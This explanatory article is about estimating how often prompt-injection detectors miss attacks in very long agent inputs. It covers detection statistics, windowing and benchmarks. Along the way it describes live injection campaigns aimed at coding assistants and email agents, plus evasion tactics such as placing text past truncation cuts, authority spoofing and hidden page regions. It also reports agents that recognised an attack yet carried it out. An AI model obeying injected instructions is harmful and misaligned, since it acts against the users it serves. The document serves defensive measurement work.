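# Estimating how often injection detectors miss attacks hidden in very long agent inputs

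## Injection detectors, recall and the problem of rare attacks

An AI agent is a system built on a large language model that carries out tasks by calling tools to search the web, open mail, read files, run code or send payments. Each tool returns text, which the agent adds to what it has already read before choosing its next step. A prompt injection is text placed in this material to make the agent follow an attacker's instruction. The attack is possible because the developer's instructions and the outside material reach the model as one stretch of natural language, with no reliable boundary between instructions and data (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*). An injection detector is a classifier or model that reads the incoming material before the agent does and flags suspected injections. The share of injections that a detector misses is hard to measure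 because real injections are rare and the material is often very long.

In July 2026 the security company Zscaler documented two live campaigns that used the technique. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports that the attackers pushed their own sites up the search rankings, where an agent was likely to find them, and hid instructions in parts of the page that people never see. One site, built for a payment scam, posed as the documentation of a nonexistent Python library called requests-secure-v2. Paganini (2026), in *Hidden Web Prompts Trick AI Agents Into Sending Money*, reports that the site targeted AI coding assistants looking for that library.

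*Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a second case, which involved email. On 22 October 2026 the company Sublime Security observed a run of fraudulent invoices for about $88,000 each, most of them addressed to financial controllers. To a human reader, the message looked like an ordinary fraud, with a forged reply chain and a discount about to expire. It also contained a line of white text, one pixel high, written in special Unicode characters and meant for any agent that summarised or acted on the email.

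A detector usually sits between the tools and the agent. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) describes a setup in which the detector screens every tool output before the agent sees it. If the detector flags an output, the system drops it or stops the task and asks a person. A miss lets the attack through to the agent, while a false alarm disrupts a task in which nothing was wrong. For example, one of the fifteen detectors that Liu tested gave its highest score, 1.00, to the message "Password updated." The software developer Simon Willison has argued that in security "a filter that catches 99% of attacks is effectively worthless", since an attacker keeps searching for the remaining 1% and needs to succeed only once. That is too strong for a detector that is one defence among several, but it explains why misses matter more to a defender than catches.

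### The running example

Suppose that a company's agents take in 1,000,000 inputs. An input is everything the detector screens as one item before the agent acts on it, such as a document, a web page or an email thread. Each input is 100,000 tokens long. A token is a word or a piece of a word, so each input has about 75,000 English words and would take a person five hours to read at 250 words a minute. Many detectors can take in only a small part of such an input at a time, so they scan it in short windows. Of the million inputs, 100 contain an injection. The detector catches 80 of these, misses 20 and raises 5,000 false alarms.

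| | Contains an injection | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 80 | 5,000 | 5,080 |
| **Passed** | 20 | 994,900 | 994,920 |
| **Total** | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The second row is the passed pile, all the inputs that the detector did not flag. Every commonly used measure is one number from this table divided by another.

| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | share of inputs containing an injection that the detector flags | 80 / 100 = 80% |
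| Miss rate (false negative rate) | one minus recall | 20 / 100 = 20% |
| False alarm rate | share of clean inputs that the detector flags | 5,000 / 999,900 = 0.5% |
| Precision | share of flagged inputs that contain an injection | 80 / 5,080 = 1.6% |
| Prevalence | share of all inputs that contain an injection | 100 / 1,000,000 = 0.01% |
| Elusion | share of the passed pile that contains an injection | 20 / 994,920 = 0.002% |
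| Accuracy | share of all inputs that the detector sorts correctly | 994,980 / 1,000,000 = 99.5% |

This imaginary detector is good by current standards. Liu set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of clean tool outputs, then counted the injections it caught. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks such as banking and travel booking, recall ranged from 0.5% to 82.2% across detectors. These figures somewhat overstate the detectors' performance, because Liu chose the thresholds using the same clean outputs as the test, and the attacks were fixed ones from public benchmarks that did not adapt to the detector.

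The prevalence of 1 in 10,000 is a guess, and probably too high for the open web. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, checked the matches by hand, and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about 1 page in 124,000. At that rate, a million inputs would contain about eight injections. The rate of criminal attacks is lower, because many of the texts they found came from site owners who wanted to keep AI crawlers away or expose them. But the count is a minimum, since a search for known phrases misses injections worded differently. Agents also don't read pages at random. The attackers Zscaler described tried to raise their sites in search rankings so that agents would land on them, and the rate among pages that agents open may be well above the rate on the web at large.

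### What accuracy and precision leave out

The company's security team knows only part of the first table. It can review the 5,080 flagged inputs and sort them into 80 real injections and 5,000 false alarms. But it knows only the total number of inputs that passed, not that 20 of them were injections and 994,900 were harmless. It therefore doesn't know the total of 100 injections at the foot of the first column, which is the denominator of recall.

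Accuracy is no help here because it is above 99% almost whatever the detector does. Nearly all inputs are clean, and the detector passes nearly all of them. A detector that flagged nothing would be 99.99% accurate. If the passed pile held 2,000 injections instead of 20, and the flagged row stayed the same, recall would be only 3.8%, but accuracy would still be 99.3%. Precision would not change, because it is calculated only from the flagged row.

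Precision of 1.6% does look like a failure, but of a different sort. It means that the team examines about 62 false alarms for every injection it finds, and most of that burden comes from the rarity of attacks. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, give the standard formula. With prevalence π, recall R and false alarm rate F,

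precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

When attacks make up one in 10,000 inputs (π = 0.0001), a detector with recall R = 0.8 and false alarm rate F = 0.005 has a precision of about 1.6%. On a test set made up half of attacks (π = 0.5), the same detector has a precision of 99.4%, with recall and false alarm rate unchanged.

Attacks usually make up a large share of the test sets used to evaluate detectors. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors that look for a hijacked agent in the record of its tool calls. In the test sets that included both normal samples and attacks or anomalies, the attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the samples. None of the eleven evaluations varied that share. At an attack rate of 2%, Abbasi and colleagues calculated that one of their own detectors would have a precision of 0.076, or about twelve false alerts for every true one. Shire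 and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, did the same calculation for detectors that screen incoming text. Their best detector had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.98. Its precision was 0.893 with nine clean inputs to each injection, and 0.070 with 999.

Google's threat intelligence staff encountered this problem when they scanned an archive of the public web, with two to three billion pages in each monthly snapshot, for known injection patterns. They reported an "overwhelming number of false positive detections", many of them research papers and security articles that quote injections to discuss them. They then passed the matches to a language model and human reviewers in turn, which improves precision but can't find injections on pages that matched no pattern. Google acknowledges that the method might miss uncommon injections.

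The false alarm rate is easy to estimate, even when a team has almost no idea of the miss rate. There are close to a million clean inputs whether the detector missed 20 injections or 2,000, so the 5,000 false alarms are about 0.5% of the clean inputs in either case.

A company cannot assume that a detector's recall in a published test will hold for its own inputs. PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in one benchmark of emails, tables and code, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo, at a false alarm rate of 1% in both cases. Liu attributes the gap largely to PIGuard's training data, which included more than a thousand full inputs from the first benchmark.

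### Lawyers had the problem first

In a civil lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, which must then search its mail and files, often millions of pages, and hand over what is relevant. Lawyers call this sorting document review. They once read everything, later used keyword searches, and since about 2005 have increasingly used technology-assisted review (TAR), in which software decides which documents are relevant or need human reading. Every method leaves a large pile of documents that the search set aside, called the discard pile or null set, and the opposing side has good reason to suspect that it contains evidence. In *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues describe an experiment that David Blair and M. E. Maron published in 1985, in which experienced lawyers who knew their document collection well believed that their keyword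 searches had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, when they had found only about 20%. Decades before anyone built an injection detector, litigators were therefore looking for rare items in a pile too big to read, with an opponent asking for proof. They began drawing random samples and arguing in court over what the samples show.

Elusion is a term from that practice. Relativity's *Review validation statistics*, the guide to a widely used review program, defines it as the "error rate of the discard pile". It is attractive because anyone can estimate it by drawing documents at random from the pile, reading them and counting the relevant ones. Ahmadia and colleagues warn against subtracting elusion from 100% to get recall, as if an elusion of 3% meant a recall of 97%. In their worked example, a collection of a million documents contains 100,000 relevant ones. The review discards 900,000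 documents, 5% of which are relevant. It therefore misses 45,000 of the 100,000 relevant documents, and its recall is 55%.

The two figures drift further apart as the thing sought becomes rarer. Elusion and the miss rate count the same missed items, but elusion divides them by the size of the passed pile and the miss rate divides them by the number of injections. Hence

miss rate = elusion × (size of passed pile) / (number of injections).

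When the detector passes nearly everything, the miss rate is close to elusion divided by prevalence. In the running example, elusion is 0.002%, or about one input in 50,000, while the miss rate is 20%, ten thousand times as large. Even a very low elusion figure doesn't show that recall is high unless the prevalence is also known.

Nobody appears to have published work applying elusion sampling to injection detectors. The idea that the method carries over is an inference from the shared arithmetic, and the two settings differ greatly. Ahmadia and colleagues treat a collection with 2% relevant documents as a hard case, where samples of a thousand or more may be too small to give a narrow estimate. The prevalence in the running example is two hundred times lower. Documents in a lawsuit are also rarely written to get past the review software, whereas an attacker may write an injection with the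 detector in mind.

### The rule of three

A sample of inputs the detector passed will very often contain no injections. Such a result limits how many injections there are likely to be among all the passed inputs, but it does not show that there are none.

Let each of n independent trials show some event with the same unknown probability p. The chance that all n show nothing is (1 − p)^n. If p were large, a run of n blanks would be very unlikely, so a run of blanks counts against large values of p. By convention the 95% upper bound is the value at which such a run would still happen one time in twenty:

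(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. So np ≈ 2.996, and

p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three. With 300 trials and no event, it gives a bound of 1%, while the exact bound is 0.994%. The approximation is always slightly higher, and so more cautious. The 95% means that if many testers used this method, no more than one in twenty would state a bound below the true value.

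The usefulness of the bound depends on what counts as a trial. Suppose the team plants 300 injections in clean inputs and the detector catches every one. Each planted injection is a trial and each miss is an event, so the upper bound on the miss rate for injections of that kind is 1%. This is a strong result to the extent that the planted injections resemble real ones.

Now suppose that the team draws 300 inputs at random from the passed pile, spends some 1,500 hours reading them, and finds no injection. The formula again gives 1%, but this time it is a bound on elusion. The 994,920 inputs in the pile could still include up to about 9,950 injections, compared with the 80 that the detector caught, so the result is consistent with a recall below 1%. Finding no injection was almost certain, because with 20 injections among 994,920 inputs, a random sample of 300 contains none more than 99% of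 the time.

The team can therefore verify the count of 80, but it cannot read the 994,920 inputs. It needs a way to learn the number 20, or at least a limit that the true number is unlikely to exceed.

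## How detectors scan a long input, and what counts as a miss

The injections a detector can catch in a long input depend first on how much of the input it reads. The fifteen detectors Liu tested accept 512 to 2,048 tokens at a time, or about 0.5% to 2% of the 100,000-token input in the running example.

### Truncating the input or scoring it whole

The simplest way to handle a long input is to truncate it, so that the detector scores only the opening. Liu followed each detector's documentation, which meant truncating long inputs for every detector except Meta's Prompt Guard models and Sheltron. Any injection past the cut is a miss, however good the classifier is. If injections were equally likely to appear anywhere, a detector that reads the first 512 of 100,000 tokens could catch only about one in 200. An attacker who knows about the cut can avoid detection by placing the injection after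 it.

Three widely used detectors from large companies have very different limits.

| Detector | Limit per call | Longer text | Calls for 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Prompt Guard 2 | 512 tokens | Developer should split it | 196 |
| Microsoft's Prompt Shields | 10,000 characters (about 2,500 tokens) | Service returns an error | 40 |
| Google's Model Armor | 65,536 tokens | Service reports a skipped scan, unless it found a match | 2 |

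The first limit comes from Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*. The second comes from Microsoft's 2024 documentation page, *Prompt Shields*. TrueFoundry's *Azure Prompt Shield*, a 2026 guide to a gateway that forwards text to Microsoft's service, gives the same figure. The third comes from Google Cloud. In mid-2025, its *Model Armor overview* gave a limit of 2,000 tokens and warned that accuracy would fall beyond it, "but no error is returned". By August 2026, Google Cloud had raised the limit to 10,000 tokens and added the explicit "skipped" result.

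That result protects an agent only if the developer's code acts on it. Code that looks only for a match will pass the unscreened text to the agent. Such inputs should be counted as passed, and any injections in them as misses, because the agent reads them as if the detector had judged them clean. Errors can also leave text unscreened. The gateway in API7's *Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails* splits long text into chunks, checks each one, and by default blocks the request if Microsoft's service fails or times out.

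A large language model used as a detector can take in all 100,000 tokens at once, so no injection is lost to truncation. Its weakness is dilution, since a 50-token injection makes up 0.05% of such an input. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PISanitizer*, argue that long inputs are hard because the injection is such a small share of them. They found that detectors designed for short texts became less effective on long ones.

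### Splitting the input into windows

Detectors usually handle a long input by cutting it into windows, scoring each one, and flagging the input if any window scores above the threshold. An input of 100,000 tokens makes 196 windows of 512 tokens, with the last one partly empty.

If the windows don't overlap, a boundary may cut an injection in two. An injection of L tokens that starts at a random position crosses a boundary between windows of W tokens with probability (L − 1)/W. For a 50-token injection and 512-token windows, that is 49/512, or about 10%. The detector may still catch a split injection if one part looks suspicious by itself. But if the order to disregard the user falls in one window and the payment details in the next, both parts may score too low to be flagged.

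Overlapping windows solve most of this. If a new W-token window starts every s tokens, any injection up to W − s + 1 tokens long fits entirely inside at least one window. Starting a 512-token window every 256 tokens covers injections of up to 257 tokens, but it requires 390 windows instead of 196. Overlap does not help when an attacker spreads an instruction over passages thousands of tokens apart, or when a sentence looks harmless without distant context, such as a request to send a file to an address given forty pages earlier.

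### The arithmetic of 196 windows

Every extra window is another chance of a false alarm. Let q be the false alarm rate per window and N the number of windows. If errors in different windows are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a clean input is

1 − (1 − q)^N.

With q = 0.1% and N = 196, the false alarm rate for a whole input is 17.8%. In the running example, the detector would flag about 178,000 clean inputs instead of 5,000. To keep the whole-input rate at 0.5%, the team needs q ≈ 0.0026%, the solution to 1 − (1 − q)^196 = 0.005. That is one false alarm in about 39,000 clean windows.

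The same detector can reach that rate only with a higher score threshold, which will miss some injections that the old one caught. Suppose the scores of clean windows follow a bell curve, and the scores of windows with an injection follow the same curve shifted upwards. A detector that catches 95% of injections at a false alarm rate of 0.5% per window will then catch only about 57% at 0.0026%. Real scores may have a different shape, so the loss could be smaller or larger. But Liu's recall figures, which allow a false alarm on 1% of tool outputs, probably overstate what the same detectors would catch window by window in very long inputs. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trade-off when varying the size of the windows.

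A rate as low as 0.0026% is also hard to verify. By the rule of three, the team would need to see no false alarms in about 117,000 independent clean windows to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher. Liu's largest clean set had 1,533 tool outputs. The company's million inputs make 196 million windows, but windows from the same input are not independent.

False alarms tend to cluster. A security article that quotes injections may cause false alarms in dozens of windows, while an ordinary invoice causes none. Suppose all the false alarms come from 1% of clean inputs, and the detector flags a tenth of the windows in those inputs. The rate per window is still 0.1%, but the detector flags about 1% of clean inputs instead of the 17.8% expected if false alarms were independent. Whatever the pattern, a rate of 0.1% per window puts the rate per input between 0.1%, if every window in an affected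 input is flagged, and 19.6%, if no input has more than one false alarm.

In Liu's results, false alarms clustered among the tool outputs of the same task. The AgentDojo tasks averaged about 3.5 outputs each, and one flagged output blocked the whole task. Prompt Guard 1 flagged 31.9% of clean outputs, and another detector, ProtectAI v2, flagged 30.1%. Yet Prompt Guard 1 blocked only 53.6% of tasks, compared with 69.1% for ProtectAI v2, because more of its false alarms fell in the same tasks.

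The team can avoid assuming that windows are independent by setting the threshold on whole inputs. It records the highest window score in each of a large set of clean inputs, then sets the threshold at the value that only 0.5% of those scores exceed. A statistical guarantee for that threshold takes more work.

Correlation between windows also affects misses. When two windows overlap, the detector may scan the same injection twice. If it missed 20% of injections on each scan, and the errors were independent, it would miss only 4% on both. But both windows contain the same malicious words, so a detector that misses an injection in one will probably miss it in the other, and the miss rate may stay close to 20%.

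### Locating the passage behind an action

A different approach is to find the few passages that matter and judge only those. *AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) starts from the action the agent is about to take, such as a payment, and traces it back to the text that prompted it.

AgentWatcher uses two language models. The first, by default Llama-3.1-8B, processes the user's task, everything the agent has read and the proposed action. Its attention weights measure how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. For each token of the outside material, AgentWatcher averages the weights from the action to that token. It then slides a 10-token window along the material, finds the window with the highest average, and keeps that window plus the 150 tokens before it and the 50 after. It repeats the search until it has three non-overlapping passages.

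The second model, the monitor, reads only these passages (about 630 tokens in total), the task, the action and a list of rules about what counts as an injection. It writes a short explanation and a verdict, and quotes the injection if it finds one. Each passage forms around a peak of attention, so a short injection at that peak is unlikely to be cut in two.

AgentWatcher cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 22% to at most 1%, while the agent's success rate on its ordinary tasks fell from 73% to 71%. On six sets of long documents and code, attacks succeeded up to 89% of the time without a defence and at most 6% of the time with AgentWatcher.

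AgentWatcher cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 22% to 1%, so it prevented about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The other 78% of attacks failed even without a defence, and AgentWatcher may have missed any number of them. These figures therefore do not give its recall.

The gain from locating passages first is also modest. When Wang and colleagues gave the monitor the entire material instead, attack success was unchanged on AgentDojo and at most 10% on the long texts. Most of the protection therefore seems to come from the monitor and its rules. Wang and colleagues attribute the weaker results of other methods of locating passages to fixed boundaries, but that can be only part of the explanation, since one method with fixed boundaries came within six percentage points of AgentWatcher on every test.

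AgentWatcher can also miss injections. The three passages make up only 0.6% of a 100,000-token input, and the injection may lie outside them, especially if it has not yet influenced what the agent does. One rule exempts content from a source the user named, so if the user asks the agent to read an email from Alice, an injection sent from Alice's hijacked account could qualify as harmless. Each check also takes about eight seconds, so Wang and colleagues recommend running it only before risky actions. An injection that uses an action not listed as risky would go unchecked.

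Geng and colleagues also use attention, but to clean the text. Their tool, PISanitizer, prompts a model to follow any instructions it finds in the text, then removes the tokens that drew the most attention. It doesn't flag inputs, so it has no recall in the usual sense.

### Units of counting

AgentWatcher gives a verdict on a step in the agent's work, while Prompt Guard gives one on a stretch of text. Their miss rates would not be comparable even on the same attacks, because recall depends on what the tester counts. The candidates are:

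- **Injected passage:** one continuous piece of the attacker's text.
- **Window:** a stretch that the detector scores separately.
- **Input:** everything the detector screens as one item.
- **Agent session:** everything an agent reads and does for one task.
- **Attack campaign:** all the injections that one attacker places for the same purpose.

Suppose two campaigns, A and B, reach four agent sessions through five inputs. Input 1 repeats its injection three times, and a window boundary splits the injection in input 4.

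| Input | Session | Campaign | Injected passages | Passages flagged | Windows with injected text | Of these, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | A | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | A | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **7** | **2** | **8** | **2** |

The detector's recall is 25% by window (2 of 8), 29% by passage (2 of 7) and 40% by input (2 of 5). If one flagged input is enough for a session or campaign to count as caught, recall is 50% by session (2 of 4) and 100% by campaign (2 of 2). But an attacker may need only one injection to succeed, so a stricter count requires the detector to flag every injected input in the session or campaign. Recall is then 25% by session (1 of 4) and 0% by campaign (0 of 2).

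The running example counts misses by input, because the system blocks or passes whole inputs and a reviewer can sample at random from those that passed. Counting this way can overstate recall, because an input with an injection counts as caught even if the alarm came from a harmless window elsewhere in it. With a false alarm rate of 17.8% per input, a detector that could not recognise injections at all would still have a measured recall of about 17.8%.

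The number of campaigns also affects how much evidence the inputs provide. If one attacker pasted the same text into 60 of the 100 injected inputs, the detector would probably catch nearly all of those 60 or miss nearly all of them. A recall of 80% would then rest on far fewer than 100 independent trials. The same is true of a test with 300 planted injections that differ by only a few words.

### Misses, obedience and harm

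An injection that the detector lets through counts as a miss even if the agent ignores it. A miss causes harm only if the agent obeys the injection and the resulting action is harmful. Wang and colleagues found that, with no defence in place, one type of AgentDojo attack succeeded 6% of the time against Claude Haiku 3 and 48% of the time against GPT-4.1-mini, both older models. If the 20 missed injections in the running example succeeded at the same rates, the first agent would obey about one and the second about ten, though the detector's miss rate is 20% in both cases. A company that counts only incidents therefore cannot work out the miss rate, and a fall in incidents may be due to a better agent rather than a better detector.

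An agent can also recognise an attack and still carry it out. In *HarnessRisk*, Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026) built 128 test cases, each pairing an ordinary task with a malicious instruction in material such as a message, web page or configuration file. They tested 14 combinations of a language model and a harness (the software that gives the model its tools, memory and permissions), running every case three times in a sandbox. GPT-5.4 then judged whether the agent had explicitly identified a concrete security risk and, separately, whether the attack had succeeded.

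GLM-5.2, running in the OpenClaw harness, identified a risk in 92.2% of runs, but the attack succeeded in 54.7%. Since these shares add up to 146.9%, both must have happened in at least 46.9% of runs. In the same harness, MiniMax M3 identified a risk in 97.9% of runs and the attack succeeded in 31.2%, an overlap of at least 29.1%. In sample checks, GPT-5.4's labels agreed with human judgements of detection 85.7% of the time and with fixed tests of attack success 89.7% of the time. Labelling errors of that size are unlikely to explain GLM-5.2's overlap of at least 47%.

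Recognising risks went with safer behaviour overall. Across 12 of the combinations, the correlation between detection and attack success was −0.71. But the same model could behave very differently in another harness. In one called Nanobot, GLM-5.2 identified a risk in 99.7% of runs, and the attack succeeded in only 12.6%. Many attacks also failed without any warning. Kimi K2.6 in the Hermes harness identified a risk in 11.7% of runs, yet the attack failed in 34.4%.

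Detection in HarnessRisk means that the agent itself noticed something wrong, so these percentages don't measure an injection detector's recall. They still matter for how a company uses a detector, because one that only attaches a warning relies on the agent to act on that warning, and the HarnessRisk results suggest that the agent often won't. If the system instead drops every flagged input, the agent never reads the malicious text in it.

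The damage may also come after the session ends. Bai and colleagues recorded separately whether an attack left a lasting change, such as a false entry in the agent's memory or an altered security setting. For GLM-5.2 in Nanobot, attacks left a lasting change in 18.8% of runs and achieved their immediate goal in 12.6%. Labelling errors could explain a gap this small. Still, a company that looks for harm only within the session would overlook an injection that changes the agent's memory and takes effect a week later.

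## Testing with planted injections

The company's team doesn't know how many injections its inputs contain, but it can test the detector on injections it plants itself. It takes inputs it believes are clean (the carriers), inserts a known injection into each, and runs the detector. The share of carriers that the detector fails to flag is its miss rate for injections of that kind. Because the team supplies the injections, it can measure this even when real attacks are rare. A few carriers might already contain a real injection, but at a prevalence of one in 10,000, a set of 3,000 would contain about 0.3 of them, too few to affect the count.

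If a detector catches all 299 planted injections in a test, the team can say with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 1%, by the reasoning behind the rule of three. Showing a rate below 0.1% takes 2,995 injections with no misses. If the team allows for one miss, it needs 473 injections to show a rate below 1%, and if it allows for two, it needs 628. The team has to choose the number of injections in advance, because the 95% guarantee no longer holds if it keeps adding injections until the result looks good enough.

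The team should score each carrier twice, with and without the injection, because a false alarm elsewhere in the input can also produce a flag. If the detector flags the clean version too, its flag on the planted version is not evidence that it can recognise attacks.

A planted attack should also enter the input where a real attacker could put it. Liu did this by planting attacks in the agent's simulated environment instead of pasting them into finished text. AgentDojo comes with the sequence of tool calls that solves each task. Liu ran those calls without a language model and recorded the clean outputs, then placed an attack at every point that an outsider could write to and ran the same calls again. Liu counted any output that changed as injected. Searching for the planted text would have missed some of these outputs, because AgentDojo reformats what its tools return and breaks long passages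 across lines.

### LongPIBench

LongPIBench, a 2026 benchmark by Liu and colleagues, applies the method to documents of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. It covers four tasks in which a language model judges a long document or drafts a reply: reviewing a scientific paper, screening a résumé, summarising an email thread and reviewing a code change. For each task, GPT-5 wrote 100 documents in stages to keep them coherent. Each task also has a set of real documents, including rejected conference papers and emails from the energy company Enron.

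Liu and colleagues tested nine detectors with an attack they call authority spoofing, in which the injection poses as a message from someone the model might trust. In the papers, it claims to come from the conference organisers and orders a score of 8 or 9 out of 9. The attack works on recent models. Averaged over the four tasks, GPT-5.6 gave the attacker's preferred answer 61% of the time with the injection and 8% of the time without it.

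The table gives the false alarm rate and then the miss rate on the synthetic documents, in per cent.

| Detector | Paper review | Résumé screening | Email summary | Code review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | 4 / 62 | 0 / 42 | 1 / 98 | 0 / 37 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 75 / 0 | 41 / 0 | 95 / 0 | 73 / 5 |
| PIShield | 0 / 34 | 0 / 45 | 0 / 85 | 0 / 13 |
| Attention Tracker | 43 / 3 | 35 / 0 | 43 / 21 | 23 / 19 |
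| DataSentinel | 100 / 0 | 99 / 0 | 77 / 14 | 54 / 0 |
| Known-answer detection | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| DistilBERT detector | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| DeBERTa detector | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 |
| Embedding-based detector | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 |

Of the last four detectors, two flagged every document, and so missed no injections, and the other two flagged no documents. These four did almost the same on the real documents, where the other five again had either many false alarms or many misses.

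PIShield looks the most usable, since it raised no false alarms and caught most of the attacks in three of the four tasks. But it was tested on only 100 clean documents, so its true false alarm rate could be up to about 3%, which would mean 30,000 false alarms among the million inputs of the running example. The miss rates are also imprecise. For example, Prompt Guard's 62% on paper review has a 95% interval of about 52% to 71%.

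Prompt Guard 2 raised far more false alarms on the long documents in LongPIBench than on short texts. At the default threshold, its two versions flagged 41% to 95% of the clean documents in LongPIBench, compared with at most 0.6% of the clean tool outputs in Liu's test. Length is a likely cause, but the two tests also used different kinds of text and may have run the model differently.

Liu and colleagues also tried scoring the documents in segments. Smaller segments reduced misses but increased false alarms, and no segment size gave any detector a good balance between the two. This is the pattern we would expect from the calculation for 196 windows if the threshold stays the same.

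The benchmark is a limited guide to the running example. Its documents are shorter than 100,000 tokens. Each one goes to the model in a single call, so the benchmark does not cover agents that work through many steps and tools. The detector tests used only authority spoofing, and the paper lists just one such text for the paper-review task. The 100 synthetic papers therefore seem to contain the same attack, so they are more useful for measuring how detection varies across papers than across attacks.

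### How length changes the result

The clearest measurements of the effect of length come from a related problem, detecting harmful content rather than injections. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 harmful-content classifiers, called guardrails, by hiding a short harmful passage in harmless Wikipedia text and varying the total length from 256 to 32,768 words. Average recall fell from 76% to 25%, but the size of the drop varied widely. WildGuard's recall fell from 86% to 0.1%, while GPT-OSS-SafeGuard's fell only from 84% to 69%.

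This fall in recall could come from the length of the input or from other text diluting the harmful passage. To separate the two, Chen and colleagues filled equally long inputs with copies of the harmful passage, so that nothing diluted it. Recall fell by only 18 percentage points, from 85% to 68%, compared with 51 points in the main test, so most of the loss seems to come from dilution. Cutting the text into short chunks restored much of the guardrails' performance, which supports this explanation.

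Chen and colleagues discarded any Wikipedia passage that at least one of a set of guardrails marked as unsafe. This kept unintended harmful content out of the filler, but it would be a mistake in a test of false alarms because it also removed the harmless passages most likely to cause them. A team testing an injection detector should not use that detector to choose its clean carriers.

Length hurts detectors that score short windows by raising their false alarm rate. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) tested the detector DeFuse on 500 clean and 500 injected documents at each of seven lengths, from 20 to 2,000 words. At every length, an injected document had at least a 99.7% chance of scoring higher than a clean one. Yet at a fixed threshold, DeFuse flagged every clean document of 2,000 words. When the threshold was instead set low enough at each length to catch all 500 injections, the false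 alarm rate was 0.2% at 20 words and 29.6% at 2,000. A detector that ranks documents almost perfectly can still be unusable at a given length if its threshold wasn't set for that length.

The two results suggest different tests for different detectors. A detector that scores each window separately gives a window the same score whatever surrounds it, so input length affects its misses only through the threshold. The team can set that threshold on whole clean inputs and then score only the windows that contain planted text. For 3,000 plants shorter than 512 tokens, that means at most 6,000 windows instead of 588,000. A detector that reads the whole input at once has to be run on all 300 million tokens, because dilution may change its output.

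Short and long inputs are easier to compare in pairs. In *MINE*, Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026) took 694 short passages, each with a question about it, and had GPT-5.4-mini expand the text before and after the sentence containing the answer. The long versions average 4,032 words, or 4,927 tokens. Both versions of a passage have the same question and answer, so a difference in results is less likely to come from harder questions in one set. The two versions still differ in more than length, because a language model wrote the added text.

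Phan and colleagues report how often attacks succeeded and how often the model answered correctly, but not the miss rate of any detector. One of their results shows a defence weakening with length. When Llama-3.1-70B was told not to follow instructions in the data, attacks succeeded 43% of the time on the short passages and 81% of the time on the long ones. With no defence, the success rates were 70% and 76%, so the attacks themselves were only slightly more effective on the long passages.

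The comparison included a trained detector that finds injected text and removes it. With this defence, no attacks succeeded at either length, but that doesn't show that the detector caught every injection or removed only injected text. Against one attack, written as a gradual change of topic, Llama-3.1-70B answered only 4% of the short questions and 20% of the long ones correctly, presumably because the detector had removed the answer along with the injection. A team can use the same pairing to measure misses directly, by planting one injection in both a short extract and the full input and counting the pairs in which the detector catches it only in the extract.

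Most of these tests use much shorter inputs than the running example. The longest inputs in LongGuard's main test are about 44,000 tokens. A smaller test in the same study used longer inputs, with attacks that open with many harmful examples. The average recall of six guardrails also fell in that test, from 93% at the shortest length to 39% at the longest. Language models that monitor coding agents also miss dangerous actions more often when those actions follow hundreds of thousands of tokens of harmless activity. So for a detector that reads the whole input, recall measured at 5,000 or 40,000 tokens probably overstates recall at 100,000.

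### Choosing carriers and hiding places

Test injections are best planted in the company's own inputs, because the surrounding text can affect detection more than the attack does. PIGuard's training data included 53 of the 62 attack texts that Liu planted in product names in a simulated online shop, but only as short standalone prompts. In the shop's records, PIGuard caught 52% of the injections that used those 53 texts and 56% of those that used the other nine. Nine texts are too few for a precise comparison, but training on an attack didn't help PIGuard much when the surrounding text was unfamiliar.

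Synthetic documents are a poor substitute for real ones, because a team that tests only on them can't tell whether its estimate is too high or too low. In LongPIBench, PIShield missed 45% of the attacks in synthetic résumés and 74% in real ones. For emails, it missed more in synthetic threads (85%) than in real ones (67%).

Testers should vary the position of the planted injection from the beginning of the input to the end. Chen and colleagues used five evenly spaced depths. Attackers may have reason to avoid the beginning even when the detector doesn't truncate the input. When Liu and colleagues moved an injection from the first line of a code change to the last, its success rate against the model reviewing the code rose from 53% to 87%.

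Language and subject matter also affect the result. Chen and colleagues replaced the English Wikipedia text with conversations, computer code or Chinese text. As inputs grew from 256 to 32,768 words, average recall across six guardrails fell from 69% to 27% in conversations, from 72% to 39% in Chinese text and from 84% to 49% in code. The decline was similar in each case, but a company whose agents mostly read code would get a misleading figure from a test on conversations.

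A detector usually sees text that other software has extracted from a file, so the team should plant injections in the original file and run it through that software. Khodayari and colleagues found that about 70% of injections on the web were in parts of a page that a browser doesn't display, such as comments, metadata and the headers sent with the page. Some extraction software discards these parts and some keeps them. If the team pastes injections into the extracted text instead, it will count misses on injections that could never have reached the agent, or overlook a hiding place that the software preserves.

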